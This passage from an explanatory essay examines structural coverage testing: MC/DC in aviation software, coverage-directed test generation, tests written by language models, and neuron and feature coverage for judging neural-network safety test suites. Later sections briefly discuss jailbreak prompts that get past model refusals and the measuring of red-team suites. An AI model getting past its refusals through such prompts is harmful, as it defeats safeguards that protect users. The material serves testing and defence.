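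The same four tests would have achieved MC/DC on the correct program, but they do not achieve it on the faulty one. An engineer who writes the missing test from the requirement should notice the wrong letter.

### Four explanations for code that never runs

Section 6.4.4.3 of the guidance gives four possible causes when requirements-based tests leave code unexercised. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, explains them in plain terms:

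- **A missing test.** A requirement calls for the code, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- **A missing requirement.** The code does something essential that no requirement mentions.
- **Extraneous or dead code.** No requirement calls for the code, and the software doesn't need it.
- **Deactivated code.** The code is there on purpose, but only for certain configurations, such as an aircraft with optional equipment.

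Each cause has a different remedy. Engineers add the missing test, or they write the missing requirement and then test against it. They normally remove extraneous code. For deactivated code, they have to show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, studied the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. It had about 6,000 lines of code, and its failure could have ended the mission. They tested the software against its specification, measured the tests' MC/DC coverage, and then wrote more tests for the parts they had missed.

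The testers had forgotten the case where the satellite entered one operating mode with its solar paddles already open. The program checked for implausible voltages and jumps in the clock, but nobody had written tests for these checks because the specification didn't mention them. One function turned out to be unnecessary because another part of the program did the same job.

The most serious error found involved the solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded them as 0 for closed and 1 for open. Developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all open" became 15, but parts of the program still checked for 1. As a result, when the paddles were open, the program used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. The effect was too small to notice in the specification-based tests, and the error was found because one branch of the code never ran.

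Most of the extra tests found nothing wrong, and the coverage work took about 40% of the testing time. Dupuy and Leveson warn that one study can't settle whether MC/DC is worthwhile, and many engineers doubted that it was. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents called the requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

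### Generated tests and a separate measurement

MathWorks, which makes the engineering software Simulink, sells tools that divide test generation and coverage measurement between them. Engineers use Simulink to build a working model of a design, and they can then generate the program's code from the model. MathWorks' *Qualified Test Generation* (2017) describes the process:

1. Engineers write tests from the high-level requirements and run them on the model.
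2. A tool called Simulink Coverage measures which parts of the model the tests reached.
3. A second tool, Simulink Design Verifier, generates tests for the parts they missed.
4. Simulink Coverage measures again to confirm that the generated tests have filled the gaps.

The last step is necessary because Design Verifier may replace parts of the model or approximate some of its numbers while it looks for tests. A test that reaches a branch in the simplified model might not reach it in the original, so Simulink Coverage runs on the original. The project qualifies the coverage report using the DO Qualification Kit, a package of documents and test cases that MathWorks also sells. It can then rely on the measured coverage without trusting the generator's report of what its tests reached.

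Potter, in *Verifying Models and Code for High-Integrity Systems*, works through an example for MathWorks. A helicopter's flight control software receives data from three sensors that measure the aircraft's attitude and heading. The software must use the middle value when three sensors are valid, the average when two are valid, and the one valid sensor's value when only one is. Potter writes one test case for each requirement. All three pass, but they cover only 97% of the decisions in the model.

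One of the gaps is that the tests never give a switch the input 0, which appears to represent the case with no valid sensors. None of the example's requirements specifies what the software should do in that case. Design Verifier generates two test cases that fill this gap and another, and the combined suite achieves full structural coverage of the code.

MathWorks treats the model as a source of low-level requirements, so tests generated from it can count as requirements-based. But the expected results also come from the model, so a pass shows only that the code matches the model, as with a qualified code generator. If the model does something dangerous when no sensor is valid, code that does the same thing will still pass. MathWorks' *DO-178C Workflow for Automatic Test Vector Generation* (2020) notes that missing coverage can result from design errors or missing requirements as well as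 from an incomplete test suite.

The 2017 description is still broadly accurate. MathWorks' current help page, *Get Started with Simulink Design Verifier*, describes the tool as a way to extend existing requirements-based tests and links to the DO-178C process that uses Simulink Coverage.

Projects can qualify Design Verifier, though. MathWorks' *Products Supported by DO Qualification Kit* lists both tools as supported up to the R2026b release. According to MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification*, the kit's support for Design Verifier in 2017 included its detection of design errors, such as division by zero. The current list names products rather than functions, so it doesn't show whether the kit now covers test generation too.

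Relying on a separate measurement requires the measuring tool to be correct. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) wrote trial programs for the FAA to check whether coverage tools followed DO-178B's definitions. They found anomalies in all three tools they tried.

Part of the difficulty was that the definitions were ambiguous. For example, some programming languages let a routine end without an explicit "return" statement, and it was unclear whether tests had to cover this hidden return. Two tools could therefore report different percentages for the same tests and program. The FAA study recommended that tests should not have to cover the hidden return.

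### Hazards missing from both the requirements and the code

Structural coverage can expose a missing requirement only if a programmer has written code for the behaviour. Suppose one of the pharmacy's programmers had added a check for duplicate refills without telling anyone. No requirement would mention the check, so the tests would probably never run the "duplicate found" branch. The coverage report would list that branch as not run, and the developers would discover that they needed a requirement.

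In the original example, nobody thought of duplicate refills, so the program has no branch to handle them. The tests could cover every requirement and achieve 100% MC/DC, and the assistant would still order the same medicine twice.

| | Code exists for the behaviour | No code exists for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A requirement mentions it** | Tests check the code against the requirement | Tests written from the requirement fail |
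| **No requirement mentions it** | Coverage analysis may find code that never ran | Neither coverage measure can find the omission |

The entry for code without a requirement uses "may" because a test for something else can run the code by chance. NASA warns that coverage also doesn't mean engineers have tested the code in every situation. The program that orders refills might run correctly for thousands of single prescriptions and fail only when a customer has two for the same medicine.

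Engineers find hazards in a separate process, the system safety assessment, where they work out how the aircraft's systems could fail and how serious each failure would be. The assessment sets the software level, which determines which objectives in Table A-7 apply. DO-178C refers readers for the methods to ARP4754A, a guide to developing aircraft systems, which refers them to ARP4761 for safety assessment.

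Programmers and designers often create "derived" requirements, which specify behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements call for. Pothon explains that DO-178C requires the software team to justify each one and pass it back to the system processes, including the safety assessment. If the helicopter's designers decided for themselves what the software should do with no valid sensors, that decision would be a derived requirement. The safety assessors could consider whether, for instance, holding the last known attitude was acceptable.

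This division of labour explains a complaint, which Dupuy and Leveson report and agree with, that MC/DC has no direct connection with a system's safety requirements. MC/DC treats decisions about cabin lighting and flight controls the same way if both are in level A software. The safety assessment has to identify which behaviour is dangerous, and the requirements have to reflect its findings before anyone can test for that behaviour.

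No objective in Table A-7 measures whether the assessment found every hazard.

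## What happens when tests are generated to reach a coverage figure

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements first and measure structural coverage afterwards. A test generator can instead start from the code and a coverage target, such as 100% MC/DC, and search for inputs that reach the target without using the requirements. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) consider it inevitable that some engineers will use generators this way to save money, and they measure how many faults the resulting test suites find.

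### Seven systems with planted faults

Four of the systems were avionics modules from Rockwell Collins, two from a cockpit display manager and two from a flight guidance system. The fifth was a NASA model of the space shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The last two were the prescription manager and alarm handler of an infusion pump, a device that delivers medicine to a patient.

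The researchers made 250 versions of each system, each with one planted fault, such as a wrong operator or variable. Testers call such a version a mutant, and a suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

A model checker generated the targeted suites. For each item a coverage criterion required, it searched for a sequence of inputs that would satisfy the item, and that sequence became a test. The researchers removed redundant tests and then compared each suite with a random suite of the same size, since bigger suites tend to find more faults however they are designed. They made this comparison for decision coverage, condition coverage (every condition takes both values), MC/DC and the stricter Observable MC/DC.

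The table gives the median share of planted faults found when the target was MC/DC:

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Pump, prescription manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
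| Pump, alarm handler | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics modules, the random tests found more faults than the tests generated for coverage. In the first display module, suites generated for decision coverage found 13.1% of the faults and random suites found 32.2%, a shortfall of 59.2%. The paper's introduction gives the maximum shortfall as only 40.6%.

The result was the opposite for the other three systems, where the targeted suites did far better than random tests but still missed more than half of the faults. Much of these systems' behaviour starts only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests rarely produce.

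Gay and colleagues also used coverage to filter random tests. They generated 1,000 tests for each system and kept only those that added coverage. On the avionics modules, the filtered suites usually found slightly more faults than unfiltered random suites of the same size. The largest improvement was 13.1%, and the largest with MC/DC as the filter was 6.8%. Filtering made little difference on the other three systems, where even 1,000 random tests left much of the code uncovered.

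### Faults that never reach an output

Gay and colleagues graded every suite with two test oracles. The first checked only the system's outputs, as most projects do, and the table above uses its results. The second also checked every internal variable. On the vertical guidance module, the suites generated for MC/DC found 59.3% of the faults with the first oracle and 100% with the second. The tests had triggered the faults, but in many cases the wrong value disappeared before it reached an output, which testers call masking.

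Take the pharmacy's order-holding program, where orders for a controlled drug (A) or a child (B) need a check. Suppose it alerts a pharmacist only when an order needs a check and a pharmacist is on duty (C). The alert is the program's only output. Three tests achieve MC/DC for both decisions:

| Test | A: controlled drug | B: child | C: pharmacist on duty | Needs a check | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
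| 1 | True | False | True | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No | No |
| 3 | False | True | False | Yes | No |

Now someone plants a fault by deleting B, so the program no longer checks children's orders. All three tests still pass. Test 3 is the only one with a child's order, and its result stays the same because the program sends no alert when nobody is on duty.

Generated tests are prone to masking because the generator does only what is needed to reach its coverage target. The model checker's tests were usually one or two steps long and left most inputs at a default value of false or 0, like C in test 3. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, which gave a wrong value more chances to reach an output.

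Observable MC/DC also requires each condition's effect to reach something the oracle checks. A generator with this target would have to test a child's order while a pharmacist is on duty, and that test would fail on the faulty program.

In the first display module, suites generated for Observable MC/DC found 90.5% of the planted faults, up from 18.6% for MC/DC. Much of the gain probably came from larger suites, because random suites of matching size also improved, from 36.0% to 83.5%. Suites generated for Observable MC/DC still beat random tests on all seven systems when the oracle checked only outputs. However, Observable MC/DC is harder to satisfy, and the generator covered only about half of its requirements on the docking model.

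The infusion pump systems also came with real faults, seven in the prescription manager and three in the alarm handler. For these, the researchers generated tests from the faulty code, as a project would, and measured the share that failed. In the prescription manager, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Observable MC/DC did better than random tests there (40.4% against 30.3%) but much worse in the alarm handler (40.4% against 94.4%). Most of the random tests' failures in the alarm handler came from one fault that made the system miss alarms during start-up.

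Many of the real faults were omissions. For example, the prescription manager had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. As with the pharmacy's duplicate refills, no branch existed for this case, so the generator did not need to test it to reach the coverage figure.

### Whether coverage matters apart from suite size

Many projects use coverage to judge an existing test suite rather than as a target for a test generator. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage is a good way to judge a suite. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, the biggest of which had 724,000 lines of code. The suites ranged from 3 to 3,000 tests.

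Across test suites of different sizes, coverage and mutation score rose together, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 means both measures ranked the suites identically). Among suites of equal size, the relationship was weaker. For Joda Time, a date library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

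Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target. They added that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may increase costs without necessarily improving quality. Their evidence for this second claim is weak because their suites rarely reached very high coverage, while an aviation project has to cover everything or explain what it missed. The strictest criterion they measured was also similar but not identical to MC/DC.

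Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that drawing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. They point out that developers don't aim for a fixed number of tests. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program, and the suite grows as a result. If aiming for coverage helps by leading people to write more tests, a study that holds the number of tests fixed removes part of the benefit.

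They also raise a statistical problem with studies that ask only whether each suite found one particular fault, yes or no. The usual correlation coefficient then can't reach 1. If a fraction *p* of the suites find the fault and the coverage scores follow a bell curve, its maximum is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where *z* is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 90% do. Lopsided cases are common. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests reveal the fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. This objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used mutation scores instead of yes-or-no results.

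Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults. They picked developers' tests at random, kept each one that increased coverage, and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault than the random ones, but much less likely than the developers' full suites, which covered the same amount of code.

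After this exchange, it still seems reasonable to treat low coverage as a warning and to use coverage to choose among tests that people wrote for other reasons. Neither paper supports ending testing as soon as coverage is complete.

A difference in coverage can also mean less when the suites come from the same test generator. Groce and colleagues compared 192 suites for each of two versions of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, half from an ordinary random test generator and half from an improved one. Overall, suites with higher coverage tended to find more faults, and coverage helped distinguish the better generator from the worse one. But when the researchers looked at each generator separately on each version, the relationship disappeared in three of the four groups.

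### A function whose every line runs

Suppose the pharmacy allows a refill of a controlled drug only when the patient has three days' supply or less. A programmer writes this function:

```
def may_refill(tablets_left, tablets_per_dose, doses_per_day):
    days_left = tablets_left / doses_per_day
    if days_left <= 3:
        return True
    return False
```

The programmer has forgotten to use `tablets_per_dose`. Two tests involve a patient who takes one tablet twice a day. The function correctly allows a refill when the patient has 4 tablets left, which is two days' supply, and correctly refuses one when the patient has 20 left, which is ten days' supply. Both tests pass, and together they run every line. They also achieve MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

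Another patient takes half a tablet twice a day and has six tablets left, which is six days' supply. The function divides six tablets by two doses a day, gets three days, and allows the refill. Refilling a controlled drug too early is on the pharmacy's hazard list.

Planting faults in the code would reveal some of the suite's weakness. If someone changes `<=` to `<`, both tests still pass, so the tester learns that no test has exactly three days left. Tests at three days and just above would catch the usual planted faults but could still miss the real one, a missing multiplication, because the tool plants faults only by making small changes to existing code.

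Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Groce and colleagues point out that tests could run every statement of the faulty code without exposing the flaw, and mutation testing doesn't appear to help either.

### Tests written by language models

Language models can write test suites that cover a lot of code, and some tools select tests for coverage. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. This suits a team that wants to catch future mistakes in working code. But if the code is already faulty, a test that exposes the fault will fail, and the tool will reject it.

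Tests can reach high coverage and still be very weak. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some suites reached 100% coverage with a mutation score of 4%. Those cases are extreme, but more detailed measurements also show large gaps.

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. They checked whether the tests that ran successfully had used the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Where a function took a true-or-false input, the tests tried each value more than 93% of the time. Where an input could be null, meaning it had no value, only 34.8% of tests tried null. The figures were 38.8% for empty inputs and 23.8% for negative numbers. The true shares may be higher, because the analysis couldn't interpret 29.3% of the inputs.

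Coverage figures can hide missing tests. Suppose a line of code checks whether text is null or empty. One test with empty text and one with ordinary text achieve decision coverage without trying null, which MC/DC would require.

The tests were even worse at checking error handling. When Shi and colleagues disabled the code that runs after an error, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time.

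Another 623 tests failed because they expected a result that the original code didn't give. The code they ran can still count toward coverage, but a failure gives someone a reason to look. It is harder to notice a test that passes because the code and the expected result are both wrong. A model given `may_refill` could work out that it returns True for the patient on half tablets and record True as the correct answer. The test would pass, then fail if someone fixed the function. FAQ 44 warns that human testers who work from the code make the same mistake.

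In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models 318 Java methods, each in a buggy and a corrected version, and collected 101,123 tests. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but its buggy version treated them as different if they were stored as different types. A model given this version wrote a test that required "abc" to differ from "abc". When given the corrected version, the same model wrote a test that required them to match.

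When the models worked from corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Among test suites from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Groce and colleagues found a similar pattern with random testers.

When the models worked from buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. Mutation scores can't replace coverage here, because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the original program, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. All 11 models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at inferring what code should do.

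### Coverage as a target and as a check

A coverage figure is most informative when the tests were not generated to reach it. In the MathWorks helicopter example, the 97% decision coverage came from tests of the requirements, so it is some evidence that those tests were broad. When a generator is set to reach 100% and does, the figure mainly shows that the generator works, which its qualification would also show.

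The same applies to planted faults once the generator has access to them. Some tools tell the model which planted faults its tests missed and ask it to improve the tests. Shi and colleagues tried one round of this with GPT-5.4. Its tests then tried a negative number in 62% of the cases where one was possible, up from 43%. But their success rate at detecting disabled error handling rose only from 11% to 13%. This may be partly because the tool that supplied the feedback could plant faults in only 45% of the error-handling blocks.

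Testers can also write new faults after the suite is finished, so that the test generator can't prepare for those particular faults. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a language model a correct program and its tests, and asked for a faulty version that would pass them all. The model succeeded 87.7% and 79.1% of the time on two standard collections of programming problems, and a larger suite confirmed that the faults were real.

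Targeted generation is still worthwhile for code that other tests rarely reach, as the docking model showed. A project that uses it can report the coverage its requirements-based tests achieved before the generator filled the gaps, and check whether the finished suite detects planted faults that were withheld from the generator.

The pharmacy's grid of 180 combinations raises the same issue. A generator told to fill every combination will reach full coverage however weak its conversations are. Suppose instead that security testers who have never seen the grid run their own red-team campaign, and their attempts fall into 150 of the combinations. The developers then have some evidence of how broad the campaign was, and they can look next at the 30 combinations it missed.

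## Coverage measured inside a neural network

Structural coverage is informative in aviation because programmers express a program's behaviour in its statements and branches. The pharmacy assistant's refill checks are ordinary code, so its developers can measure coverage there. Its dosage answers come from a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than written by programmers.

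The program that runs the model is short and repetitive. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), multiplies lists of numbers by the weights in layer after layer, picks the next token and starts again. It follows the same steps whether a customer asks about opening hours or a lethal dose, so one harmless conversation could run nearly every statement in the program. Most of the remaining lines would handle cases such as overlong inputs. Decision coverage and MC/DC add little, because the program's few decisions rarely depend on what the text means.

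### Neuron coverage and its variants

Researchers have looked for a substitute in the network itself. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to produce one number, its activation. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. For a test suite *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*:

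NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a tiny network has four neurons and the suite has two tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dosage question | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Refill request | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first test activates neurons 1 and 3, and the second adds neuron 2, so coverage is 75%. The same tests give 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 50% at 0.75, whereas statement coverage doesn't depend on a setting like this.

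Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, varies with the input and the network. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks.

Later variants ask for more than a single crossing of a threshold:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If neuron 4 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, the two tests reach two of its five sections.
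- Boundary coverage counts activations below or above the range seen in training. Strong activation coverage counts only those above it.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

### Adapting MC/DC to neurons

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In the version called sign-sign coverage, positive and negative values replace true and false. Covering a pair of neurons takes two inputs. Between them, the first neuron must change sign, every other neuron in its layer must keep its sign, and the second neuron must change sign:

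| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron in next layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | + | − | + | − | − |
| Input B | + | + | + | − | + |

These inputs cover the pair formed by neuron 2 and the neuron in the next layer, but three other pairs remain uncovered even in this small example. According to *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the purpose of covering pairs is to test how simpler features affect a more complex one, as well as whether each feature appears.

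The difficulty is that switching from one realistic input to another usually changes many neurons at once. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) reports that sign-sign coverage rises very slowly as a tool adds tests, and describes a looser version that lets a chosen share of the neurons change together. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes the MC/DC adaptation for assuming that every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The adaptation doesn't extend to attention networks, which include today's language models.

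The amount of computation is another obstacle. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Antidote or Placebo?* that it grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. For the pharmacy's 1,000 conversations and a model with a million neurons, that is on the order of 10^18 steps. They left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments.

The MC/DC criteria remain practical for smaller networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that measures these criteria along with neuron coverage and its variants. The paper applies the metrics to image classifiers and TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft along taxiways.

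### Early experiments on image networks

Most of the early evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A network is robust if small changes to its inputs rarely cause wrong answers.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each classifier on the images from each attack, which brought the total to 100 networks. They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness and found only limited correlation. Retraining with images that raised coverage did not reliably make a network more robust.

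Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage finds more failures. They added the goal of activating inactive neurons to two standard attack methods, and used these to generate 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with the attacks' success in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. The images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose.

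Some earlier successes probably came from the search method. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that tools which found many faults while raising coverage found them because they were already searching for adversarial examples. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided search with attacks that use the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to make an error more likely. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the coverage-guided search was less effective.

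In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement called Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. It needs no threshold, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite still contains the original tests.

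To keep the score from falling, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests run first, all four count and the score is 62.5, but if the ±10 tests run first, the score stays at 100. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to work out how much remains to cover.

### Harmful and ordinary prompts

Many of these criteria are hard to compute for language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) report that storing a model's internal states took 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 queries, which amounted to only 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore ruled out k-multisection and boundary coverage, which need each neuron's range over the whole training set.

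In one study, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, produced different activations from normal queries. A classifier using these differences labelled 93.61% of queries correctly on average. This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about attacks. It doesn't establish that a coverage total measures the quality of a safety test suite, because the total can combine that information with everything else the neurons respond to.

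Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tested this directly. They started with a suite of harmful prompts and added one of four kinds of prompt: more harmful requests, paraphrases of existing ones, harmless requests, or jailbreaks that had succeeded. They measured the change with five neuron-level criteria and with six criteria of their own, called RACC. The table gives the average changes for three models on SorryBench, a benchmark of harmful requests:

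| Prompts added | Neuron-level criteria | RACC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful requests | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Paraphrases | +7.8% | +1.7% |
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +7.7% |

Harmless requests raised the neuron-level figure more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. On a second benchmark, they raised it by 43.3%. A pharmacy could therefore improve its score by adding harmless questions, such as ones about opening hours. Basic neuron coverage hardly changed in any of these tests, because the original suite had already activated about 99% of the neurons.

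RACC avoids much of this problem by ignoring most neuron activity. The researchers run 100 harmful prompts through the model and find the 64 directions along which its internal states vary most. They then measure how far each test shifts those states along each direction and along combinations of directions. In another experiment with suites of 100 prompts, coverage rose as the number of harm categories increased from two to five to ten.

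But the directions come from harmful prompts that somebody chose. If the pharmacy's developers based their prompts on the ten listed hazards, a request to refill two prescriptions would look like an ordinary order. RACC is designed to be insensitive to ordinary prompts, so the duplicate-refill test would probably add little or no coverage.

Ren and colleagues used a different comparison, with older language models doing tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They began with 5,000 inputs that the model handled correctly. At a threshold of 0.25, these inputs alone activated 96.6% of Llama-2's neurons and all of the neurons in BERT, an earlier Google model. They then made small changes to the text. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" in one question left the model's answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

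Altered inputs that caused errors and harmless altered inputs increased coverage by nearly the same amount. In models of the type that includes Llama, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing inputs and by 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Across all criteria and models, the advantage of the error-causing inputs was only 0.32%, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new.

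The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, they correctly ranked a varied suite above suites made by repeatedly altering a few inputs. They could help the pharmacy's developers notice that all 100 drug-interaction conversations pair warfarin with aspirin, but wouldn't show whether more varied conversations concerned the right hazards.

### Interpretability features as units of coverage

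A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Another language model can then label each feature from the texts that activate it.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features as the units of coverage. They add up each feature's activation across a benchmark and divide the total by the average for all features, so a score of 1 means average coverage. In a suite of ten benchmarks run on Llama 3.1 8B, 314 features scored almost zero. These features had labels such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification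 and compliance requirements".

A label like that is much more useful than the number of an inactive neuron, because a tester can read it and write a test. But most gaps don't matter. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't need to cover cooking times. Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model to identify the missing features that seemed within each benchmark's scope. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses feature coverage to generate varied data, likewise counts only the features relevant to a task. In both cases, the coverage figure means little until a person or model has judged which features are relevant.

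The dictionary is also incomplete. Bohacek and colleagues note that their method can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports that autoencoders recover a concept less reliably if it was rare in or absent from the text used to train them. Rare hazards are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the total.

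### Tracing an inactive unit to a requirement

An engineer who finds an unexercised branch of code can read its condition and look for the requirement behind it, but this is rarely possible with an inactive neuron. The neuron has no readable condition, it may contribute to many behaviours, and no requirement explains why it is there. A tester can search for an input that activates it, but cannot tell from the neuron what the model should do with that input.

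A test suite with 100% neuron coverage can also miss failures, which is just as serious a problem. A model can fail when neurons that the tests activated separately are active together for the first time. After such a suite, the assistant could still order the same medicine twice, and the coverage report would show no gap to investigate.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) restores the link to requirements by a different route. A language model reads a list of requirements and a test, and the method measures how surprising the model finds the test. It then makes the model pay more attention to one requirement, Rᵢ. The test covers that requirement if the surprise, H, falls far enough:

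H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ

T is the test, R is the full list of requirements, the plus sign marks the emphasised requirement, and τ is a threshold of zero or less. For example, a conversation about an early refill should become less surprising to the model when it concentrates on the rule against early refills. Because this is a form of requirements coverage, it can't be used to find a requirement that nobody wrote.

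Features might do better on that point. Code has no branch for duplicate refills if no programmer thought of them. But a model trained on medical text may have learned about patients who take one drug under two names, even though the pharmacy's developers never listed that hazard. If the dictionary contains a feature for this hazard and no test activates it, a coverage report could alert the developers.

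They would still have to notice it among thousands of other inactive features. And a test might activate the feature with only a question about what a brand name means, without giving the assistant a chance to order twice. Bohacek and colleagues looked for gaps in benchmarks, so their results don't show how often this approach would find a hazard that experts had missed.

### Choosing new tests

Defenders of these measures can reply that a coverage figure can be useful without proving that testing is complete. Even Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, and warn mainly against making it the goal of test generation.

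Ren and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They changed words in existing inputs at random and, in the guided version, kept any altered input that increased coverage for further changes. Random changes produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts. Guidance from basic neuron coverage produced 1,604, a negligible gain, but combining it with boundary and strong activation coverage produced 2,045, which is 29% more than random changes, for about four and a half minutes of extra computing. But the comparison was with random changes, and a red team would normally have a stronger attacker available.

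Wei et al. and Zhou et al. also propose using coverage to decide which tests to run first and which to drop as redundant. Testers can benefit from this without claiming anything about the final coverage percentage, because the failures they find are real either way.

All of these criteria require access to the model's activations. A pharmacy chain that rents its model through a supplier's interface generally sees only the text that goes in and comes out. It would have to ask the supplier to take the measurements, or measure the coverage of its tests from that text alone.

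## Coverage of hazards, operating conditions and attack techniques

Testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs can still measure coverage against a list of hazards, conditions of use or ways of attacking the system. The pharmacy chain could write such a list without help from its model's supplier. But leaving a hazard off the list doesn't lower the coverage percentage, so the percentage means little until someone has examined how the list was made.

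### Where a hazard list comes from

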